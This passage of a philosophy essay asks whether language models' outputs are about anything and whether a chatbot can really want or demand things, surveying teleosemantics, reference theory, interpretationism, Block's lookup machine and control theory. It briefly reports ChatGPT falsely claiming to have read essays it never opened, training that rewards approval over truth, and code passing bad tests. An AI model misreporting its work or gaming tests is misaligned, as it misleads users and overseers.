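In the sink example the judges knew the right answer. If they had believed the myth, the same training step would have lowered $w$ to 0.73 and raised $v$ to 2.27, making the model more likely to repeat the myth. Training reinforces the answers judges approve of, which aren't always true. *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a Stanford student project, cites two papers from 2023 as evidence that human raters favour answers that match a user's existing beliefs over accurate ones.

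*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses this to raise an objection from within teleosemantics. It concludes that a model's states after pretraining represent which words occur together, and that later training shifts them towards representing what people believe rather than the world.

This is the same problem as the frog's, with truth in place of the fly and approval in place of the small dark thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that approval is only the means by which selection works, much as survival is for the frog, and nobody thinks the frog's signal is about survival. That reply is reasonable if judges check answers before rating them, but it fails if they go by what sounds right. They then also reward false answers that sound right, whereas a frog gets no food from a pellet. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the old worries about exactly which content a state has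 misguided, because they want a theory of content to be useful in science, not to answer every metaphysical question. That is easy to accept for frogs but harder for models, because much of the dispute is about whether a model's states concern the world or people's opinions of it.

Some training does not use human opinion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) mentions work that rewards models by rule in mathematics, logic and competitive programming, where a program can verify the answer. Code, for example, has to run and return the right numbers. But the reward is for passing the test, and code can pass a bad test without solving the problem.

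Coelho Mollo and Millière also make a more tentative argument about the first round of training. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the sentences. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers found patterns in its activity that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and when they changed a square in that activity from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

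So something in the model tracks the position, presumably because this helped with prediction. But Othello is an unusual case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, while no list of sentences determines what water does in a sink. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect ordinary language models to have states like this only in limited areas.

### Whose functions are they?

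A critic may accept all this but say that the functions belong to the developers, who wanted accurate answers and hired the judges. The model's states would then have a function only in the way a fuel gauge does, because of what people want from it.

A farmer who breeds dogs to find truffles decides which puppies to keep, and she wants truffles, which the dogs may not. A dog's sense of smell could still be about truffles regardless of how she interprets it, and she may have no idea what goes on in the dog's nose. Developers likewise choose what to reward without choosing, or usually knowing, which internal states will bring the reward about. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their question is whether a model's states have content of their own, not whether other thinking beings played a part in how they got it.

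However, the dog had a sense of smell before anyone bred it for truffles, while the model had nothing before its training. One reader of the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, which people also tune until it works. Dretske could say that an engineer connected a thermostat's metal strip to the heater because the engineer saw what the strip indicated. No engineer does this for any particular state in a trained network. That is a real difference, though people still decide what counts as success, and it is hard to say how much that should matter.

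Other philosophers think the developers supply the meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a chatbot's names are connected to the chains of communication behind people's use of them, but holds that its outputs can still have meaning and truth-value, with reference derived from design intention. This would explain how a chatbot's statements can be true, but it wouldn't give the chatbot any aboutness of its own.

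### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact replica of him. The replica walks into his house and seems to recognise his friends, but it has never met them. If what a thought is about depends on its history, the replica's thoughts are not about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM". Developers train one model in the normal way and give another random starting values, which by an extraordinary coincidence exactly match the first model's values after training. The two models therefore produce the same probabilities for every input. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the first has states about the world. No process has selected the second model's states for anything, so none of its outputs counts as a success or a failure. A little further training would begin to change that.

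When an operator loads a chatbot onto another server, however, the copy has its values because training selected them, just as a newborn's heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did.

Many people find it incredible that two systems could be alike in every detail while only one has thoughts. Dretske tried to make this easier to believe by imagining another accidental duplicate, this time of his Toyota. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't move as the tank empties, but the gauge doesn't seem to be broken, because nobody built it to measure fuel. The example works well for gauges, but it is much harder to accept that a man who sits down in Davidson's kitchen and asks for a glass of water has no thoughts.

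Enactivists avoid this problem because they base a system's standards on how it is organised now, whereas teleosemanticists base them on how it came to be that way. On the enactivist view, a bacterium that came together by chance would have standards from its first second, because it would need sugar at once and would starve without it. A language model has plenty of the relevant history but very little of the organisation, so the two accounts disagree sharply about chatbots even though both start from biology.

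### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts the two conditions but thinks that Coelho Mollo and Millière picture reference too simply. They describe it as a representation "hooking onto" a thing, which suggests a single line from the word "Paris" to the city, a picture Rhee calls *referential atomism*. Nobody can look into another person's head and find such a hook. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can answer questions about it, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, take corrections, and keep to the subject.

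Rhee proposes that reference works through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that together pick out the same thing. A person's profile of the Golden Gate Bridge might include having walked across it in the fog. A language model has no such memories, but it has learned many relations between the bridge's name and other words. Training encodes those relations as numbers that are spread across the network and overlap with other profiles, and the surrounding text determines which of them are active. Rhee cites as indirect evidence the patterns that researchers have found inside models for particular entities, facts and emotions.

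This improves on the sink example, in which one state did one job. It also explains how a model could refer to water fairly well in a conversation about plumbing and badly in one about being thirsty. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the model's states can have meaning independently of any interpreter, but Rhee allows the model only a derivative kind of reference, whose source remains human practice. A profile theory alone can't decide between them, because a rich set of relations might be borrowed or the model's own. The answer still depends on whether training gives the states functions of their own.

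In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match any human concepts. A state might track a feature of the world that matters for prediction or reward but has no word in any human language, just as the frog's signal may mean neither "fly" nor "small dark thing".

### Aboutness without wants

If teleosemantics is right and training is the right kind of selection, a chatbot's poem about rain could be about rain in a way that the label on a bottle is not about water, and the lack of a body wouldn't prevent this. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand language or perform linguistic acts such as making statements. They point out that cells in a person's visual system represent edges without understanding anything about them.

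A state can indicate water without being a desire for it. Millikan thought that some simple signals both indicate and direct, as when a frog's signal shows where the food is and sends the tongue there. She explained desires in broadly the same way as beliefs, by their function, which for a desire is to bring something about. A child who says "Give me water" has asked before and got a drink. When a chatbot prints the same sentence, the states that produced it are there because they led to text that was likely or that judges liked, not because they led to getting water. On this account, those states may well be about water, but their function isn't to get it. A model that developers reward for completing tasks, such as booking a table, is a harder case, because its training may select states for what they bring about.

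## The views that a language community or an interpreter gives meaning

Suppose a chatbot tidies a spreadsheet as asked and then prints "I demand to be paid". According to theories based on living need, the senses or training history, whether the chatbot means this depends on the chatbot itself or on its history. Two other theories start with other people. According to one, the sentence has a meaning because English speakers have given its words meanings. According to the other, the chatbot wants payment if an observer can best make sense of what it does by supposing that it does. Both theories have to explain what the sentence means and whether anyone has demanded anything.

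### Referring to trees you can't recognise

Many people know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. If someone like this points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam explained this partly by *deference*, meaning that the speaker uses "beech" for whatever the experts use it for.

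Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both use the word "water" and believe the same things about the liquid. Even so, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community has always used it for the liquid on its own planet. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name, and anyone who later gets it from them can refer to the same person, even if most of what she believes about him is false.

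In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply these ideas to language models. In their example, a student called Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, so one false sentence was enough to let him refer to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

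A model trained on that line has much the same link to Peano as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's lack of experience of Peano is no reason to deny that its word refers to him. Whether it does refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, which they don't claim to settle. Models are good at learning how words relate to one another, which helps answer a sceptic who might say that members must draw the usual inferences from the community's words. A sceptic who says that members must intend to use words as the community does is harder to answer. Young children can refer without thinking about their speech community, but a speaker may still need an implicit aim of conforming to its usage. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model has such an aim.

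Luke, like the newspaper reader who learns about Obama, already has words connected to things he has seen and touched. Izzy, Mandelkern and Linzen's other example, lacks this advantage because he has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and turns his brain activity into replies. He gradually learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" as well as remarks about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that he belongs to the speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

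That seems right about "Peano". But when Izzy asks to get out, we take him to want to get out because he is a human being shut in a chamber. His example shows that someone could make a demand without sensory contact with what he is talking about, but it doesn't show whether something that isn't alive could make one.

### Meaning without intentions

Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from did. Otherwise, if someone named her dog after Fidel Castro, the dog's name would refer to the Cuban leader, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, tries to do without this intention. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of a language, but it doesn't follow that everyone who relies on those conventions needs such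 intentions.

Grindrod borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The *producers* of a name can recognise its bearer and add to what the community knows about him, while its *consumers* only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still talk about him. On Grindrod's account, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It depends on people who have met the things it writes about, as does a historian writing about Aristotle. But the historian is also a producer of other names, such as her children's.

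Evans himself thought that a speaker had to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, partly because two people can have the same name. Grindrod drops that requirement, and so needs another way to settle which Castro a sentence is about. One suggestion is that later parts of the conversation could settle it.

Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory, which treats words and grammatical forms much as it treats the beaver's tail-slap. People keep using a form because its usual effect serves both speakers and hearers. The imperative, for example, has the function of getting hearers to comply. A particular "Pay me" inherits this function from the earlier uses that it reproduces, whatever its speaker has in mind. A language model reproduces earlier uses, unlike ants that trace "Pay me" in the sand, because its training makes it sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used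 the words. Grindrod admits that this is an unusual way for a word's function to help explain its use. The theory also gives the function to the words without giving the model any aim of getting paid.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, go further and deny that intentions fix the meanings of people's words either. They begin with three claims that can't all be true:

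1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whatever produces them intends to communicate something.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Sceptics usually reject the first claim, and some defenders of machine minds reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. They point out that if you mean to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but say "rats" by mistake, you have said something false. You would lose the point in a quiz, even if everyone knew what you meant. In another case, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message she meant for her child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". The nurse carries out a test on a patient and can fairly say he was following the doctor's instructions.

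Stone and Stojnić think that which word a string of letters is depends on the process that selected it. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment, which goes back through French to Arabic, and one for noise, which someone coined in Middle English. When you talk about tennis, you produce the word from an entry in your mental dictionary that connects to the first history. A language model has no such entries, but training makes its representations of "racket" differ, because it has to predict "serve" near some occurrences and "din" near others. Stone and Stojnić think that this is enough for the model to produce English words. They compare it to a chess program, whose moves are chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

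### Who is "I"?

On all these accounts, "demand" and "paid" have their usual meanings when the chatbot prints them. "I" is less straightforward because its reference changes with the speaker. If a plumber had asked the chatbot to write a letter to a customer, "I" would refer to the plumber. In the spreadsheet case, there is nobody else for "I" to refer to.

Grindrod thinks any theory that leaves out intentions still has to explain how words like "this" and "that" get their reference. Stone and Stojnić think the rules of language determine what such words refer to. Their best evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Unless the speaker stresses "her", people hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even when the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention determined the reference,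 the sentence should sound fine.

Stone and Stojnić apply the same approach to a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT in 2025. She sent it links to her essays, and it praised them. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied "I am actually reading them—every word", but it hadn't opened them. Stone and Stojnić call such claims false. A string of letters with no meaning can't be false, so they must take "I" to refer to the chatbot.

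If so, "I demand to be paid" means that the chatbot demands payment. A person can normally make this sentence true by saying it, as she can make a promise by saying "I promise". But if the chatbot has demanded nothing, its sentence is meaningful but false, like its claim to have read the essays.

The obvious objection is that conventions explain what the words mean but not what the speaker means by them. Stone and Stojnić accept this. They say chatbots needn't mean what they say, and use their theory to criticise chatbots for flattery and for making things up. Their theory is a good reply to anyone who calls the output meaningless, but it barely affects the argument from poems and demands, which was about whether the machine demands anything. The nurse followed the doctor's message because it came from someone who had the authority to give instructions and would have to answer for them, so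 the message doesn't show that there can be an instruction with no want behind it.

### A library with no author in it

On another view, a chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings, but the chatbot borrows those meanings from people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea before raising a problem for it. In their version of the distinction between original and derived meaning, only someone with beliefs, desires and intentions can give words *basic* meaning, and any other meaning is *derivative*. For example, if the wind blows a page of a Shakespeare biography into a faulty photocopier, the copies are still about Shakespeare, but only derivatively.

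But a chatbot prints new sentences, which have no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald answer this with simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a pile of books. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke, like sand dunes in the shape of a sentence. Another program replaces the name in a real sentence with a different one. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure of the original.

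Lederman and Mahowald think that a language model preserves intelligibility, which is more demanding than preserving grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. A model trained on text that makes sense produces text that makes sense, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. On this view, when a chatbot produces "I demand to be paid", the sentence gets its meaning from people who have written about their wages. The chatbot hasn't demanded anything, just as a library that keeps a striker's pamphlet doesn't make the striker's demands.

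*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* presents a similar view as a diagram with two routes. A person can consult texts, interpret them and arrive at claims about the world, and she also has a direct connection to the world through experience. The other route is

$$\text{person} \rightarrow \text{prompt} \rightarrow \text{model} \rightarrow \text{output} \rightarrow \text{claims about the world}.$$

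This route has no arrow for experience, and its last arrow stands for the user's interpretation of the output. People can go from the sentence "snow is white" to snow, but the paper says a model only rearranges quoted sentences, and calls this "re-quotation".

The diagram makes the view clear but does little to support it. The last arrow belongs to the user only because the paper assigns it to her, and a defender of machine meaning would say that the output was already about snow before anyone read it. The machine's lack of experience would matter if every speaker needed experience of snow, but Izzy has none either. The paper does describe human grounding as having several parts, one of which depends less on the senses.

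### Answering for what you say

According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Other people can ask her for reasons, decide whether she is entitled to what she said, and hold her to it. *A Categorical Analysis* concludes that language models don't take part in this practice, because it requires genuine agency.

Brandom's condition extends to demands. If a cleaner demands to be paid, her employer can ask which hours she means or tell her that he has already paid. If he pays her now, she has to accept that the matter is closed. The chatbot can do some of this on the screen. If asked what the payment is for, it will probably mention the spreadsheet. But a user with a complaint would take it to the company that runs the chatbot. *A Categorical Analysis* mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers,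 and the airline had to pay.

If Brandom's condition is right, the chatbot's lack of a living body isn't the direct reason it hasn't demanded anything. It hasn't done so because nobody treats it as bound by its own words. That could change if a marketplace let software agents hold money, sign contracts and forfeit a deposit when they broke one. Some people would then say the agents had become answerable, while others would say the marketplace had only found a convenient way to settle disputes between the agents' owners.

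Meaning something by one's words can't depend only on being treated as answerable for them. A court in a slave society might have refused to hear a slave's claim for wages, but he had still demanded them. He could give reasons, keep track of what he had said and recognise when somebody had met his demand. If that ability is what matters, we need to ask how much of it a chatbot has, which depends on what it does over time as well as on its legal position.

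### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald used a guessing game to challenge the library view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for the person, and give facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone had called him that before. The library view has trouble explaining this because a library can only pass on references that are already in its books.

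Someone who wants to keep the library view has to find another person to borrow the reference from. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who gave feedback during training could have supplied it, but they expect that a model without this feedback would play the game well enough too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, but the same model could have come from a team that only wanted to measure the probability of sentences.
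- The user might have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random prompt generator could have produced the same request by chance.
- A reader might supply the reference by understanding the text. They find this the most promising answer, but readers can also make sense of words that the wind has drawn in the sand.

They say it would be simpler to suppose that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre, but Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, but misremembers the history and gives facts that fit Robespierre. They think her text is still about Robespierre, so her intention doesn't determine whom it is about. This is debatable, because Luke's only belief about Peano fits Gödel, and yet his word still refers to Peano. Stone and Stojnić could reply that "Peano" already had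 a history when Luke learned it, while "Marion Starlight" is new, but it is at least as natural to say that the friend was talking about Barras and got her facts wrong.

### Wants as good predictions

To suppose that GPT-4 intended something is to take what Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. It is usually much easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed that your rook is undefended than by studying the electricity in its circuits or working through its code. On Dennett's view, a system that you can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and wants, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

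Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald state it roughly as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be simple enough and must accurately predict what the system would do in many other circumstances. For example, someone could in principle explain why a woman buys a coffee by describing her cells. Saying that she wants coffee and thinks the café sells it is far simpler, and also predicts that she will go elsewhere if the café is shut.

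They don't ask anyone to accept interpretationism outright. Suppose you give it a 30 per cent chance of being true. At first you think that if it is true, there is a 50 per cent chance that language models have beliefs and wants, and that if it is false, there is a 10 per cent chance. Your overall probability is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22.$$

Then you hear about Marion Starlight, and the 50 per cent goes up to 80. If nothing else changes, the total rises to

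$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31.$$

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how such examples can be evidence for someone who thinks that interpretationism is probably wrong.

The main objection to interpretationism is that it ascribes wants to too many things. It might imply, for example, that an apple falls from a tree because it wants to be on the ground. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this hypothesis is no simpler than gravity and makes worse predictions. An apple that wanted to be on the ground should roll off a shelf when it gets the chance, but apples on shelves stay where they are. A thermostat is a harder case, because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees does predict when the heater will come on. The AI pioneer John McCarthy was willing to ascribe such states to thermostats but thought it more useful to ascribe them to machines whose workings we can't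 easily see. An interpretationist who doesn't think thermostats have wants can say that ascribing one adds nothing to the rule in the thermostat's manual.

The theory is stricter about the chatbot's sentence than the objection suggests. If the chatbot wanted to be paid, we would expect it to act on that want. It might refuse another task until the money arrived, or look for evidence when the user claimed to have paid. A typical chatbot would probably do the next task anyway, and if the user typed "I've just paid you", it would thank her. A want for money predicts this behaviour badly. If the chatbot wants anything, it more likely wants to give replies that suit the conversation. So an interpretationist can say that the chatbot has wants but hasn't sincerely demanded payment.

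Now suppose that the same model runs an online freelance business. It withholds each finished file until the client's payment clears, sends reminders and detects forged receipts. When this agent writes "I demand to be paid", we can predict much of what it does next by supposing that it wants the money. By the interpretationist's standard, it has made a demand, even if its owner gets all the money and the agent loses nothing when a client refuses to pay.

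People who accept the argument from the body say that the agent only behaves as if it wanted the money. Interpretationists can reply that nobody has direct access to a human freelancer's wants either, and that we ascribe them on the same sort of evidence. But we also know that the freelancer has rent to pay and gets hungry. The real disagreement between the two sides is whether these facts only help us predict her better or are what makes her want the money.

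### Taking a chatbot at its word

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue for the even more generous conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, one that can make assertions, give commands and want things. They start with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when you ask it what the capital of France is. They then add assumptions about how mental abilities are connected. For example, something that understands a question and answers it presumably has beliefs about the subject and intended to answer. The argument depends on trusting the observations more than any theory of what a mind must be made of or how it must work, and they say it doesn't depend on functionalism.

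They also argue that odd behaviour, such as a chatbot's blunders, doesn't show that a system has no mind. A child may refuse to answer a question and burst into tears because her imaginary friend told her to, but she still has beliefs and wants.

Cappelen and Dever describe many objections as a "game of lacks", in which a sceptic names something that ChatGPT doesn't have and says that a mind needs it. The items they discuss include a body, pleasure, aboutness of its own, and wellbeing, without which nothing is better or worse for it. The last of these is very close to the second premise of the argument from the body. There are two direct ways to answer such an objection, which are to deny that ChatGPT lacks the thing or to deny that a mind needs it. There is also a third, which they call "ponens-ing a tollens" and which means running the sceptic's argument backwards. The sceptic argues:

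1. Only something that can feel pleasure can want anything.
2. ChatGPT can't feel pleasure.
3. So it doesn't want anything.

Someone who is sure that ChatGPT wants things can keep the first premise and conclude that it feels pleasure. Both arguments are valid, so which one you should accept depends on whether you are more confident that ChatGPT feels no pleasure or that it has wants.

This makes the observations very important, but they are weaker than they look. People also say that a search engine "found" a hotel or that a test "found" an infection, without thinking that either has a mind. Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or metaphorically when they say that ChatGPT understands a question. Even if they are right, much more is needed to show that ChatGPT has communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what such intentions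 would be in a system whose workings we partly understand.

In the spreadsheet case, the observations even conflict. The chatbot prints "I demand to be paid", which is as good evidence of a demand as its reply about Paris is of an answer. But when the user asks whether it was serious, it probably apologises and explains that it doesn't need money. A person might also back down, out of embarrassment or fear, while still wanting her wages. We could check whether she still wanted them by looking at what she did the following week, but most chatbots would show no sign by then of having made the demand.

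## Whether any system only turns inputs into outputs

*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that if two tasks reduce to one another, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing". The post proposes this as a rule for judging remarks like the one people often make about chatbots, that they aren't really writing poetry but just predicting tokens.

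The author defines a task as a particular change in the state of the world. Task $X$ reduces to task $Y$ if and only if, for every machine $A$ that does $Y$, there is another machine $B$ such that

1. $B$ does $X$ by interacting with $A$, and
2. $A$ and $B$ together don't use much more time, energy, hardware or money to do $X$ than $A$ uses to do $Y$.

In the post's Google Maps example, the phone, strictly speaking, just lights up pixels. But someone who looks at the screen can walk to the pub by the shortest route with almost no extra effort, and the author thinks this is all we mean when we say that the phone found the route. In the same sense, a bucket counts sheep if a shepherd can use it with pebbles to count them, and ChatGPT writes poetry if someone can use it to write poetry.

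The author also argues that a sceptic has no good reason to accept that a machine multiplies matrices but deny that it recognises dogs. Nothing in a computer's circuits determines whether a string of ones and zeros stands for a whole number, a letter or a date. Saying that the machine multiplies matrices therefore already goes beyond describing its voltages, and depends on how people use the machine. The author says the same argument applies to descriptions of people.

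This is a good answer to someone who grants that computers multiply but denies that they sort photographs. It is less helpful with demands, because the rule defines what a machine does by what somebody can get out of it. By that rule, the debt-collection firm's chatbot demands money only in the sense that somebody can use it to demand money, just as somebody can use the bucket to count sheep.

### Copying a poem by Rilke

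One reader of the post made a similar objection, using poetry as an example. The person using a calculator makes sense of the display, whereas a poet makes sense of her own words as she writes. The reader concluded that writing a poem involves more than turning inputs into outputs, because the poet's internal states matter too.

The reader then tested the definition on the poet Rainer Maria Rilke. Suppose Rilke writes a poem and you copy it onto a blank page. The two of you have used hardly more effort than Rilke did alone, so under the definition, copying reduces to writing. Yet a teacher who asked for a poem would be unhappy to get a copy. The post's author replied that copying turns one page of poetry into two, while writing turns no pages into one. A photocopier can't write poems, and Rilke might have been unable to copy a poem somebody handed him. The reader answered that you could copy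 one poem while Rilke wrote another next to you, which would still satisfy both conditions.

The reader is right about the definition, but the example doesn't refute the rule. The definition lets $B$ do all the work as long as that work takes little effort compared with $A$'s, so copying a page reduces to almost any laborious task, such as building a house. But the rule applies only when each task reduces to the other, and writing a poem doesn't reduce to copying, because someone with only a photocopier still has to come up with the poem.

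Defining a task as a change in the world has a bigger problem. A schoolboy who writes out a Rilke poem from memory also starts with no pages of poetry and ends with one. He would probably fail if the poem had to be about whatever subject the teacher named, but he could pass that test as well if he had memorised enough poems.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is also finite. Block imagined a very large team of programmers recording all those in which one party's replies make sense. They might choose the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random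 and prints its second sentence. If the judge types "Are you thirsty?", the machine might print "Yes, give me water". If he then types "Here you are", it picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, which might thank him.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if it had come about by accident, without programmers, because it would still do only the most elementary processing.

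Nobody could build it. Block starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour. This gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, namely the capacity to respond sensibly, and that one possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

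*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but says that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows this. It compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man is whispering to him. The comparison describes the machine's flaw well, but a woman who couldn't hear the whispering would have to find out how the suitor was producing his lines, which is close to Block's point.

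### Why this doesn't refute functionalism

Block argues against behaviourism, which in its simple form says that wanting something is being disposed to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. On this view, we could in principle define a want with a list of rules of the form "given input $I$, it will produce output $O$". Behaviourists already had trouble with such lists, because how a want makes someone act depends on her other mental states, which the lists leave out. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if she believes that it is ice cream and not axle grease offered as a joke.

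Functionalists hold that a system could have all the right input-output relations and still not want anything, because it also needs internal states that affect one another in the right ways, as Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*. A thirsty child reaches for a glass because she wants water and believes the glass contains some. If you tell her it contains gin, her belief changes but her want doesn't, so she goes to the tap. Block's machine has no separate state that corresponds to her want. It uses a record of the conversation so far to find the next sentence. A functionalist can therefore agree that the machine wants nothing.

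Block is not a functionalist, though. He imagines a body whose head contains little men, each with one simple job. For example, when the card on the wall shows G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they reproduce the pattern of causes and effects among a person's mental states, but Block doubts that the result has a mind. Some functionalists reply that an internal difference can't matter if it could never affect behaviour. The lookup machine is a good answer to that reply, but functionalism doesn't depend on the reply.

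Anyone who wanted a conversation could use the machine to have one, so by the LessWrong rule it converses. But it would meet that rule whether or not anything in it wanted the water.

### What a target adds

A heater can follow a simple rule from inputs to outputs and still have something like a goal. Suppose that it makes a room $o$ degrees warmer than the air outside, which is at $d$ degrees. A sensor in the room then reads

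$$p = o + d.$$

The heater has a target of $r = 20$. Every minute it changes its output in proportion to how far the reading is from the target, say by half the difference:

$$o_{\text{next}} = o + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - p).$$

The output stops changing only when $p = r$, so it settles at $o = r - d$. When it is 12 degrees outside, the heater settles at 8. If the outdoor temperature suddenly falls to 5, the room drops to 13. The error is now 7, so the output rises by 3.5 to 11.5, then by 1.75 to 13.25, and so on until it settles at 15 and the room is back at 20.

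An observer who records only the outdoor temperature and the heater's output will find that the output, once settled, is always 20 minus the outdoor temperature. She may conclude that the heater just turns an outdoor temperature into an amount of heat. She could build a heater that does work that way, with its only sensor outdoors. The two heaters would behave alike until somebody opened a window and the room lost 3 degrees, when only the original would increase its output.

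| Conditions | Heater with a target | Heater that follows the weather |
|---|---|---|
| 12 degrees outside | Output 8, room at 20 | Output 8, room at 20 |
| 5 degrees outside | Output 15, room at 20 | Output 15, room at 20 |
| 5 degrees outside, window open | Output 18, room at 20 | Output 15, room at 17 |

So you can find the target by pushing the room's temperature away from 20 degrees and seeing whether it comes back. The test is less exact with many real controllers. In the equations of *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022), the output is proportional to the error, so some error has to remain to keep the heater on. If the output were 100 times the error and it was 12 degrees outside, the room would settle at about 19.9 degrees.

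Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, argues that psychologists have often made the observer's mistake about people. In his example, a supervisor tells a boiler attendant to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. The pressure may fall because somebody in another building has started a machine, which the attendant can't see. The gauge shows him the actual pressure, but he knows the target only from the supervisor's instruction at the start. The reading also depends partly on what he has just done to the burner, so it isn't simply a stimulus he responds to. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, makes the same point about blood sugar. A sugary meal disturbs something the body is already regulating, rather than acting as a stimulus that causes a response.

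Powers admits that the theory he builds on this, in which all behaviour controls perception, is a minority position, but the point about the observer doesn't depend on that theory. The heater still turns inputs into outputs, because its output at any moment is its starting output plus half the sum of all the errors so far, which is a function of its past readings. The room returns to 20 degrees because the heater follows this function and can warm the room. A system can therefore turn inputs into outputs and also have a target.

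### Whose target it is

Somebody set the number 20 on a dial. Powers says that people usually set a machine's target this way, but that in an organism a higher system inside it sets the target. For example, signals from higher in the nervous system set the muscle length that a spinal reflex maintains.

However, moving the dial inside the system doesn't show whose target it is. Suppose the heater's maker adds another loop, which lowers the room's target to 17°C when the month's electricity bill is on course to exceed £100. This higher-level loop now sets the room's target from inside the machine, but the householder is still the one who cares about the bill. The boiler attendant, by contrast, got his target from his supervisor but made it his own, perhaps because he wants to keep his job.

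So where a target comes from doesn't determine whether it belongs to the system. Enactivists say a target is a system's own when the system exists only by pursuing it. That would explain the difference between the attendant's body and the heater, but it would have to be broadened somewhat to cover steam pressure. Someone who doesn't accept it still has to explain what the heater lacks.

### One pass and many

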